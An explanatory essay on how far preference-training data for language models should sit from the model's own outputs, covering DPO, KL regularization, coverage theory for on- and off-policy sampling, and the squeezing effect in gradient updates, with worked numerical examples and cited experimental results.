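# How far preference data should sit from a learner's current competence

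## What preference training is, and three kinds of distance

Preference training is a late stage in making large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, a person or another model marks one as better, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Some developers use responses that the model itself produced. Others use responses from stronger models, weaker models or people, and opinion on the right choice has shifted. According to Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, data sets from around the release of the open model Tülu 3 in November 2024 suggested that some responses needed to come from the model being trained. In 2025 the developers of two other open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, paired chosen responses from Qwen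 3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size. The theory was that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

### From imitation to comparison

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

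Before preference training, developers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses token by token. Preference training works on whole responses, as Lambert explains, and unlike SFT it includes rejected responses as examples of what to avoid. It typically starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for comparison.

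A preference pair records which response won but not by how much. To turn such verdicts into numbers, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge picks response 1 over response 2 to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances, so under this model a pair of terrible responses carries the same signal as a pair of excellent ones if the score gap is the same.

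Training a model to raise its scores without limit would damage it, because the scores only approximate what people want. The standard remedy is a penalty on drifting from the reference model, in the form of the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

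The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means an average over responses drawn from the policy. If only two responses exist, and the reference model splits its probability evenly between them while the policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the measure is not symmetric. In the direction shown here, the penalty is heaviest where the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that had almost none under the reference model.

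Combining score and penalty gives the KL-regularized objective, which asks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The ideal policy is thus the reference model with each response reweighted by its score. With $\beta = 1$, an extra point of score makes a response 2.7 times as probable relative to its rivals; with $\beta = 0.1$, about 22,000 times. Since the solution multiplies existing probabilities, a response that the reference model would almost never produce stays rare unless its score is high relative to $\beta$. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that the divergence of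 the ideal policy from the reference model cannot exceed the score gained divided by $\beta$. This is because staying at the reference model incurs no penalty, so moving away is worthwhile only if the gain in score at least covers the penalty. The objective therefore favors nearby responses to some degree before anyone has chosen any data.

### The DPO loss

Early systems pursued this objective in two steps, first training a separate reward model on the pairs and then running reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both. Write $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference model, and $\rho^*$ for that ratio under the ideal policy. Rearranging the exact solution then expresses the score through the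 ratio:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \rho^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The last term is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), where $\rho_\theta$ is the ratio for the policy in training, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

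$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \log \rho_\theta(y_r)]\big)\Big].$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y_c)$ is the factor by which the chosen response's probability has changed since training began, and $\rho_\theta(y_r)$ is the same factor for the rejected response. The difference of their logarithms, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as the score difference. The function $\sigma$ turns this difference into the probability that the chosen response wins, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is close to one. The loss is averaged over all pairs.

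If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied chance that the chosen response wins has risen only from 50% to 53%. To reach 90%, the two shifts must multiply to a factor of about 3.5 billion, which is a change of less than 4% per token when spread over two responses of 300 tokens each.

Each training step raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implied scores rank wrongly. At the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every ratio between their probabilities equals one. Every pair therefore has the same loss and gets the same weight, no matter how far its responses are from what the model is likely to produce.

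*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) stresses that DPO's ratios compare changes relative to the reference model, not raw probabilities. A model can rank a pair correctly in this sense and still be more likely to produce the rejected response than the chosen one. The loss also permits likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls during training.

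DPO is no longer the usual choice at the frontier. In *Lecture 6* of a course built on the textbook, Lambert thinks it can produce a solid model but not the best one, though he lists Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among recent models that used it or a closely related method. DPO is convenient for studying distance because the data can sit in a fixed file, which a researcher can swap while keeping everything else the same.

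### Who wrote the responses, and when

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained, or from a very recent version of it. Off-policy data come from people, other models or a much older version of the model. Online and offline describe how the data are collected. In offline training the data set is complete before training starts, whereas online training keeps adding responses from the model as it changes. *BPO* (2024) warns against treating online and on-policy as synonyms, since an online run can still learn partly from responses that an earlier version of the model produced.

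Researchers still use these terms loosely. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, finds no agreed definition of online and offline. It bases the distinction on whether feedback arrives in real time, but mentions other researchers who would call training against a fixed reward model offline. Lambert describes a similar disagreement about "on-policy". In reinforcement learning, the term means only data from the exact current state of the model, but in preference training it often includes anything sampled from the same version of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint.

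The standard DPO recipe falls between these usages. Rafailov and colleagues sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, collect preference labels once, and train on them. The data are on-policy by any definition at the first step, but the responses stay fixed as the model changes, so a thousand steps later they come from an earlier version of it. The recipe also allows public datasets whose responses came from another model. In that case, they first train the reference model on the chosen responses with SFT, which brings it closer to the data.

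In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested cases between the extremes. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on responses from a copy of itself, and varied how often they updated the copy to match the model in training. Before this training, the model scored 47.4% on the Math500 set of mathematics problems. Training on responses sampled once, at the start, raised the score to 53.7%. Refreshing the copy every 100 updates gave 58.9%, every 10 updates 57.2%, and at every update 58.7%. The standard errors are above one point, so these last three results are too close to distinguish. A lag of 100 updates did no measurable harm here, which is a good reason to count responses from a very recent version of the model as on-policy. When the copy was never refreshed, the model scored about five points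 lower, even though all the responses came from its own earlier version.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes fully online training, in which the current model produces two responses at each iteration and a second language model immediately picks the better one. The reference model can stay fixed even when the data are new. In the online scheme that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses, each round samples from the latest policy, but the penalty still measures drift from the original policy.

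A single pair can also combine a response from the model with one from another source. *Style-Debiased DPO* starts from data in which the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own attempt. If that attempt happens to be right, the loss penalizes a correct answer.

### Likelihood distance, quality distance and pair gap

Labels such as "off-policy" identify where a response came from, but not how far it is from what the model would do. "Far" has at least three meanings here.

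Likelihood distance is how improbable a response is under the current model. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token, on geometric average, a probability of one half. Off-policy responses tend to be further away by this measure. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy responses on 2,000 prompts, and all the starting models it tested gave higher probability to their own responses. But authorship is only a rough guide to likelihood distance. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, found that two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-13B, assigned much lower perplexity to answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 than to answers written by people. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) ignores authorship and counts a response as on-policy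 if its probability under the reference model exceeds a small threshold.

Fluent text can have low perplexity even when its way of reasoning is unfamiliar to the model. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) therefore puts the model's own answer to a different question in the prompt, as a sample of the model's style, before computing the candidate's perplexity.

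Quality distance is how much better or worse a response is than what the model now produces. Researchers measure it by correctness when answers can be checked, and otherwise by a reward model's scores or a win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the response over the model's usual output. Pair gap is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response. It equals the chosen response's quality distance if the rejected response is typical of the model, but otherwise the two can differ. For example, two poor answers have a pair gap if one is slightly better than the other, even if the model already does better than both.

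A school problem from Ren and colleagues shows that a model's likelihood of writing a solution doesn't always track the solution's quality. The problem asks for the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human-written solution is a one-line calculation, with a remark that the sides form a Pythagorean triple. GPT-4's solution states the theorem, substitutes the numbers and simplifies line by line. Both arrive at 17. The terse solution is less familiar to a model that already solves the problem the longer way, but it is no better. Small differences per token compound, so a 100-token solution with a perplexity of 3 is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times less probable than one of the same length with a perplexity of 2.

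If the model attempts a harder problem sixteen times and we keep the attempt with the highest score, that response may be far better than the model's average, even though the model wrote it unaided. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that picking the best of $n$ attempts gives a distribution with a KL divergence from the original model of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and a win rate against a single attempt of at most $n/(n+1)$. For sixteen attempts, the limits are 1.84 and 94%. No response becomes more than sixteen times as probable as before, a far smaller shift than in the geometry example. Pairing the best attempt with the worst, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for open-ended prompts, therefore gives a wide pair gap with almost no likelihood distance.

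### The question in testable form

Human motor learning, the study of how people acquire skills such as throwing or balancing, is a natural comparison because researchers in the field have long studied how hard practice should be for a given learner and when a teacher's help should stop. One of its main claims is that people learn most from practice at an intermediate functional difficulty (how hard the task is for that learner under those conditions). Another is that frequent augmented feedback (information a coach or device adds to what the learner senses) improves performance during practice but can leave the learner dependent on it. Responses beyond a model's ability look somewhat like a task that is too hard, and responses from a stronger model look somewhat like a teacher's help.

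Replacing a model's own responses with those of a stronger model usually changes likelihood distance, quality distance and the pair gap all at once. It also changes coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses of the ideal trained model. If the score improves, any of these changes could be responsible. An informative experiment increases one distance while keeping the others as steady as possible, and separately measures the effects on a given model's task score, training stability and retention of earlier abilities.

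## Theory: how much data is needed when responses come from far away

Of the quantities that change when a different model writes the responses, coverage is the one that theorists have tied most directly to the amount of data a learner needs. The simplest definition takes the distribution $\mu$ that produced the data and the ideal policy $\pi^*$, and looks for the response that the data underrepresent most:

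$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a worked solution and a bare guess, and the ideal policy writes each half the time. If the starting model writes the worked solution 1% of the time, the coefficient is 50. About 98% of the pairs sampled from this model consist of two guesses, and a label on such a pair gives no information about worked solutions.

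The strength of the penalty on drift from the reference model, $\beta$, limits how poor that model's coverage can be. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can't make any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. For preference data, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) lists an error bound with this exponential factor and no coverage coefficient.

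### Coverage in terms of features

Counting responses one by one is too pessimistic for language models, which carry over what they learn about one response to similar ones. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, therefore describe each response by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and study policies of the form

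$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)}.$$

Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the starting model $\pi_0$. The target has unknown parameters $\theta^*$ at most a distance $R$ from $0$, and the learner must estimate them from labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Coverage now compares how much the features vary. If $V(\pi)$ is the covariance matrix of the features when $\pi$ writes the responses, the coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which

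$$v^\top V(\pi^*)\,v \;\le\; C\; v^\top V(\mu)\,v \quad \text{in every direction } v.$$

Variation matters because a comparison is informative about a feature only when the two responses differ in it. In the two-response example, let a single feature be 1 for the worked solution and 0 for the guess. If the worked solution has probability $p$, the feature's variance is $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.25 under the target and 0.0099 under the starting model, so the coefficient is about 25.

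Kim and colleagues also define a local coverage $C(r)$, the largest coefficient among all policies whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of the target. It never exceeds $e^{2r}$. In the example, distance is the difference in log odds, so a model that writes the worked solution 1% of the time is 4.6 away from one that writes it half the time.

| Distance $r$ from the target | General bound $e^{2r}$ | Two-response example |
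|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 55 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 403 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 38 |

The bound is crude, but coverage can indeed grow exponentially in $r$. In the example, it grows roughly as $e^r/4$ at large distances, and Kim and colleagues construct problems with many responses where it grows roughly as $e^r$.

### Sampling once and sampling repeatedly

Kim and colleagues prove that when all the data come from the starting model, any method of learning from $n$ pairs has an average error in $\theta$ of at least about $\sqrt{C(R)/n}$ for some target, ignoring factors that depend on the number of features. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ for every target therefore takes at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. In the hard cases behind the proof, the starting model puts nearly all its probability on a few responses while the target spreads it almost evenly, so the learner has to wait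 for rare samples to get the information it needs.

An on-policy learner can change where its samples come from. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyze, each round draws $n$ pairs from the current policy, collects labels, and finds the policy with the lowest DPO loss on the new pairs alone. The starting model remains the reference throughout. If the policy is at a distance $r_k$ from the target before a round, then afterwards, roughly,

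$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects the constants. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target. Samples from the new position have better coverage, so the next batch reduces the error further with the same number of labels.

In the two-response example with $A/n = 0.1$ and a starting distance of 5, three on-policy rounds reduce the distance to 1.9, then 0.48, then 0.33. A learner that draws all three batches from the starting model only gets to 1.1. A fourth on-policy round would barely help, because coverage is almost perfect by then and only a bigger batch can improve precision.

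Up to constants, the part of the number of pairs needed that depends on coverage is $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for on-policy training and $C/\varepsilon^2$ for offline training. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a coverage coefficient $C$ of 1,000, that is about 4,600 pairs for on-policy training and 10 million for offline training.

This comparison overstates the advantage of on-policy training, because the total number of pairs required also includes a term of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ that doesn't depend on coverage. With $R = 5$, this term is 250,000 pairs, far more than the 4,600 in the comparison. The advantage is then a factor of about 40 rather than 2,000, and if $C$ is no larger than $R^2$, the bounds don't establish any advantage.

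The gap also depends on what $\varepsilon$ measures. Here it is the distance between parameters, and since the KL divergence from the target is at most the square of that distance, 0.01 is a strict standard. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the two factors are only 0.7 and 4. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) instead measures the shortfall in the KL-regularized objective, for a related problem in which the learner makes one choice per situation. The amount of offline data needed there is proportional to $C/\varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 multiplies $C$ by 100 rather than 10,000.

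Both kinds of learner first need about $C$ pairs. A policy can't find out that a response is good if it never produces that response, so a learner's own samples are least useful when the target is far away. When coverage worsens quickly with distance, Kim and colleagues' analysis supports using a large first batch, smaller batches as coverage improves, and a large last batch for precision.

### Covering the target without being close to the learner

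The coefficient measures how well the data cover the target and doesn't treat the learner's own samples differently from any others, so these results don't imply that data should be close to the learner. Kim and colleagues note that if another language model wrote the responses, that model's coverage replaces the starting model's in the lower bound. In the two-response example, a model that writes the worked solution 40% of the time has a coefficient of 1.04. A learner therefore needs about 1/24 as many pairs from that model as from its own starting model, even though the learner assigns those worked solutions a low probability.

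A stronger source isn't always better, though. A model that writes the worked solution 99.9% of the time has a coefficient of 250, ten times worse than the starting model's, because nearly all its pairs contain two worked solutions. Taking one response from each model would avoid this, since the two responses would differ about 99% of the time.

Kim and colleagues go further and design a sampler for which the number of pairs needed doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient. Half of each batch comes from the current policy. The other half comes from a G-optimal design, a fixed distribution computed before training that spreads prompts and responses over the feature space so that no direction remains poorly measured. After one round, the fixed half has made the estimate accurate enough in every direction that the new policy covers the target well. The second round samples partly from that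 policy, and training can stop there. Each round needs about $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, where $d$ is the number of features and the error is now weighted by how much the features vary in each direction under the target. The fixed half is chosen without regard to how likely the learner is to produce its responses. But the method requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and their main experiments on language models don't include it.

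A more practical version of the idea is to sample many responses and pay for labels only on the most informative pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove upper and lower bounds on the trained policy's shortfall that match up to constants. Both are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\big),$$

where $I$ measures how much an error in each parameter direction damages the policy and $\Sigma$ how much the chosen pairs reveal about it. In the two-response example, labeling only pairs that differ makes each label about 50 times as informative as labeling random pairs from the starting model.

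In simulations with known scores, Han and colleagues compared this criterion with uniform sampling and with sampling in proportion to the starting model's probabilities. Proportional sampling did worst. In one simulation it hardly improved as the budget grew, because it kept comparing responses that the model already favored. They also trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 175 labeled pairs. Using the criterion to choose each pair from eight responses gave a better balance between score and drift than taking two arbitrary responses. However, all eight came from the starting model, so the criterion could not select a response that the model had not sampled. If a model writes a worked solution 1% of the time, eight attempts include one for only about 8% of prompts.

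### Why DPO may need wider coverage than online training

Research on coverage in preference training grew partly out of attempts to explain why two-stage reinforcement learning, which is online, tended to do better in experiments than DPO, even though both pursue the same objective. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proposed that the two methods need different kinds of coverage. Their guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, meaning that the starting model gives enough probability to every response that any policy might produce. Online reinforcement learning only needs coverage of the policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model.

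Their argument for the difference uses three responses, of which the starting model produces only two, with equal probability. Suppose the ideal split between those two is 60 to 40. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between responses in the data, which contains only those two. A policy with probabilities of 59.1%, 39.4% and 1.5% has the same odds between them as the ideal policy, and so the same loss, even though the third response may be terrible and the KL penalty for producing it is infinite. An online method samples from the policy during training, so it sometimes draws the third response and incurs the penalty.

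How far this carries over to real models is uncertain. A language model gives every response some probability, so its global coefficient is finite, but a single 100-token response with a perplexity of 3 pushes it above $10^{47}$, and a guarantee with such a large factor is useless. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, also point out that it is unclear whether DPO would arrive at the bad policy in the counterexample. Offline learning does not always need global coverage either. For a related problem, *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* gives an offline algorithm that needs coverage of only the optimal policy.

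Song and colleagues tested the mechanism. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on a fixed data set and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own responses, which need no labels. They trained two small Pythia models to summarize online posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. Since the on-policy responses added no preference information, the gain must come from controlling drift. HyPO still had a lower win rate than full online reinforcement learning, so drift is probably not the whole explanation.

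A simulation by Song and colleagues shows why coverage of features can matter more than coverage of individual responses. They gave 100 responses 16 shared features and trained on pairs drawn from only 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, even as the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell (a case of likelihood displacement). In a second simulation, where the responses shared no features, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses but could not favor good ones over bad ones.

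### When the assumptions fail

If the policy class contains the target policy and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the source of the responses affects how much data DPO needs but not which policy it approaches as the data grow, provided the responses cover the alternatives. Without these assumptions, the source can also affect which policy DPO approaches.

Gopalan and colleagues examine a policy class that is too limited to represent the true scores. DPO then finds the closest scores that the class can express, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. In their example, three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the starting model gives each a probability of one third, so coverage is as even as possible. The policy has a single parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of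 the first response therefore lowers the probability of the second, which is the best response.

If nearly all the data compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%, and the average score falls from 1 to 0.85, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. If most comparisons are between the first and second responses, the average score rises to 1.20. Equal numbers of all three comparisons, which sampling from this starting model would produce, also move the policy in the right direction, so the failure requires both a lopsided data set and a limited model.

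Two-stage reinforcement learning can't lower the average score in this way if it has learned the scores accurately. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that the two-stage method and DPO both recover the ideal policy given infinite data, if the reward model and the policy are both expressive enough. Whether large language models are expressive enough is an open question, since the number of possible responses far exceeds their billions of parameters.

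The Bradley-Terry assumption rules out cycles, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show that such preferences can keep repeated on-policy training from converging. Their main analysis uses Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that doesn't assume Bradley-Terry scores, and they find similar behavior for DPO. Suppose that each response in a three-way cycle beats the next 75% of the time, the reference model is fixed and $\beta$ is 0.1. This meets their condition for oscillation, so fully on-policy training oscillates indefinitely around an even split among the three responses. If half the responses come from a fixed source, the condition no longer holds. Off-policy data can thus stabilize training in a way that Kim and colleagues' setting rules out.

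Cycles may not be common, however. From human ratings of model responses, Chen and colleagues constructed 4,924 consistently ordered sets of four responses and only 118 cyclic ones, even though they picked the rating criterion at random for each pair, which makes cycles more likely. When preferences are ordered and the latest policy replaces the reference model in every round, the policy eventually collapses, putting all its probability on a single response. Kim and colleagues warn of the same collapse in REBEL, a method that penalizes drift from the previous round's policy. In their chat experiments, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

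Kim and colleagues also assume a judge who gives new labels in every round according to the true preferences. In practice the judge is often a reward model, and if it is wrong, the policy converges to the reward model's errors. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* considers a reward model trained on the same pairs that offline DPO uses. Sampling from the policy then adds no information about preferences. If the reward model and the policy can also represent the same scores, ideal online and offline training reach the same solutions regardless of coverage. Online DPO nevertheless beat offline DPO in the paper's tests on Pythia models, which better coverage with fresh labels can't explain. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them.

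The theorem's batch sizes are not a practical guide either. Even with ten features and favorable conditions, its explicit constants multiply to about 280,000 before the coverage coefficient is included. The theorem also assumes fixed features, whereas training a neural network changes its internal representation of a response.

Kim and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy DPO on real models. For summarization, they trained Pythia-1.4B either for five rounds, with new responses each round, or for five passes over the first round's responses. The on-policy model kept improving, while the off-policy one leveled off after the first pass and then declined somewhat. For chat, they started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% against GPT-4 Turbo. Three on-policy rounds raised this to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, while three off-policy passes raised it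 to 41.3%. The on-policy and off-policy models scored similarly on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but they don't test its rates. The theory compares learners by how many labels they need, and in the summarization experiment the on-policy model received labels on five times as many pairs. Both models also learned from Pythia's own responses, so the experiment compares fresh samples with old ones. It doesn't show whether another model's responses would have covered the target better.

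## What one update does to likely and unlikely responses

Coverage affects how much data a learner needs in total, but it doesn't explain what happens at each training step, when a batch of pairs slightly changes the model's parameters. Distant responses could cause problems during these updates even if they are informative. Researchers' explanations mostly start from the gradient of the DPO loss.

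### The gradient and its weight

For a single pair, write the implied score difference as

$$m = \beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_c) - \log \rho_\theta(y_r)],$$

so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,w\,(u_c - u_r), \qquad w = \beta\,\sigma(-m),$$

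where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the gradients of the policy's log probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. Training moves against the gradient, so the step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with the same weight $w$. The weight starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair and then depends only on how much the ratio of the chosen to the rejected probability has changed. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight halves once that ratio has grown by a factor of about 59,000.

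This contradicts an argument sometimes made for on-policy data. In *P2-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use only the model's own responses to train models that answer questions about images. They justify this partly by arguing that the gradient vanishes when the chosen response is strictly off-policy. In their argument, as the response's probability under the reference model goes to zero, the ratio $\rho_\theta(y_c)$ and therefore $m$ go to infinity, so the weight goes to zero.

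That holds only if the policy's probability for the response stays fixed while the reference model's shrinks. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the ratio starts at one, however small the probabilities are. For the weight to fall to 1% of $\beta$ (again with $\beta = 0.1$), the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of about $10^{20}$. The limit therefore describes a policy that has already learned a great deal from the pair. The KL penalty doesn't shrink the first step, though Zhang and colleagues are right that it limits where training can end up.

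The other factor in the gradient is larger for unlikely tokens. A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and turns the logits $z$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of $\log p_k$ is $1-p_k$ with respect to token $k$'s own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other token $i$'s logit. The derivative with respect to a token's own logit is therefore 0.1 if the token has a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 if it has a probability of 0.01. So distant responses cause bigger changes per token, and the concern should be what effect those changes have.

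### Pushing down an unlikely option

Suppose a context has four possible continuations, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step pushes one of them down by adjusting the logits. If $k$ is the option under pressure and $\eta$ the step size, the change in each log probability is, to first order,

$$\Delta \log p_i = \eta\,\Big[p_i - \mathbf{1}(i=k) + p_k - \sum_j p_j^2\Big],$$

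where $\mathbf{1}(i=k)$ is 1 for the option under pressure and 0 for the others.

| Option | Probability | Change when the step pushes down D | Change when the step pushes down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.36 |
| C | 0.09 | −0.44 | +0.25 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.52 | +0.17 |

The changes are in log probability, as multiples of the step size. When the step pushes down A, the most likely option, all the others gain. When it pushes down D, only A gains. D has almost no probability to lose, so about 87% of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not in the training pair. This happens because the step raises every logit except D's in proportion to the option's current probability. A's logit rises by 0.70, much more than B's 0.20 or C's 0.09, so B and C end up less likely than before after normalization.

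*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect and proves that, for a simple classifier, pushing down one option's probability always raises that of the most likely other option. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the effect with three classes. Once the classifier has been trained to favor class 0, pushing down class 1 also lowers class 2, and only class 0 rises.

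A model's own responses consist mostly of tokens it considers likely, so pushing them down tends to spread probability among the alternatives. Responses from other sources contain more tokens it considers unlikely, and pushing those down concentrates probability on what the model already preferred. Ren and Sutherland use this squeezing effect to explain why running off-policy DPO for too long can make even the desired responses less likely. The same effect may partly explain why pairs from very strong models have harmed a weaker one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already ranks low. The loss on such a pair can be small while the push on the rejected response remains disproportionately large.

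The effect can be severe in a real model. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a very small language model, on Anthropic's data set of helpful and harmless conversations. The average log probability fell by 26.4 for rejected responses and by 11.9 for chosen ones, so a typical chosen response became about 150,000 times less likely. Meanwhile, the log probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.9.

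### Why the two halves of a pair don't always cancel

The table describes a downward push alone, but a DPO step also pushes the chosen response up. If the chosen and rejected responses are two options in the same context, most of the side effects cancel. Let $e_c$ and $e_r$ be vectors with a 1 for the chosen or rejected option and 0 elsewhere. The combined change in the logits is then proportional to

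$$(e_c - p) - (e_r - p) = e_c - e_r.$$

The update changes only the logits of the chosen and rejected options. If B is chosen and D is rejected, B's log probability rises by 0.81 and D's falls by 1.19, while A's and C's each fall by 0.19, all in multiples of the step size times the weight. The chosen option always becomes more likely, so the update doesn't simply favor the option that was already most likely, which gains nothing in this example.

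In real data, the chosen and rejected responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that token, the downward push on the rejected response has no upward push in the same contexts to offset it, and squeezing can occur.

If a model had separate logits for every context, this would do little harm, because it would only affect how the model continues once it has started on the rejected response. A small step on its own pair couldn't lower the chosen response's probability, since the pushes cancel before the two responses split, favor the chosen token at the split, and only raise the probability of the chosen response's tokens afterwards. But a language model uses the same parameters in all contexts, so making a phrase less likely in the rejected response also makes it less likely in similar contexts, including in the chosen response. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning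 Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), splits the influence of one training example on another into the size of the original push, the similarity of the two examples to the model, and the effect of normalization.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one update on a single pair made the chosen response and a response similar in meaning more likely, made the rejected response less likely, and barely changed unrelated responses. Many chosen responses became less likely when they made one update on a whole data set.

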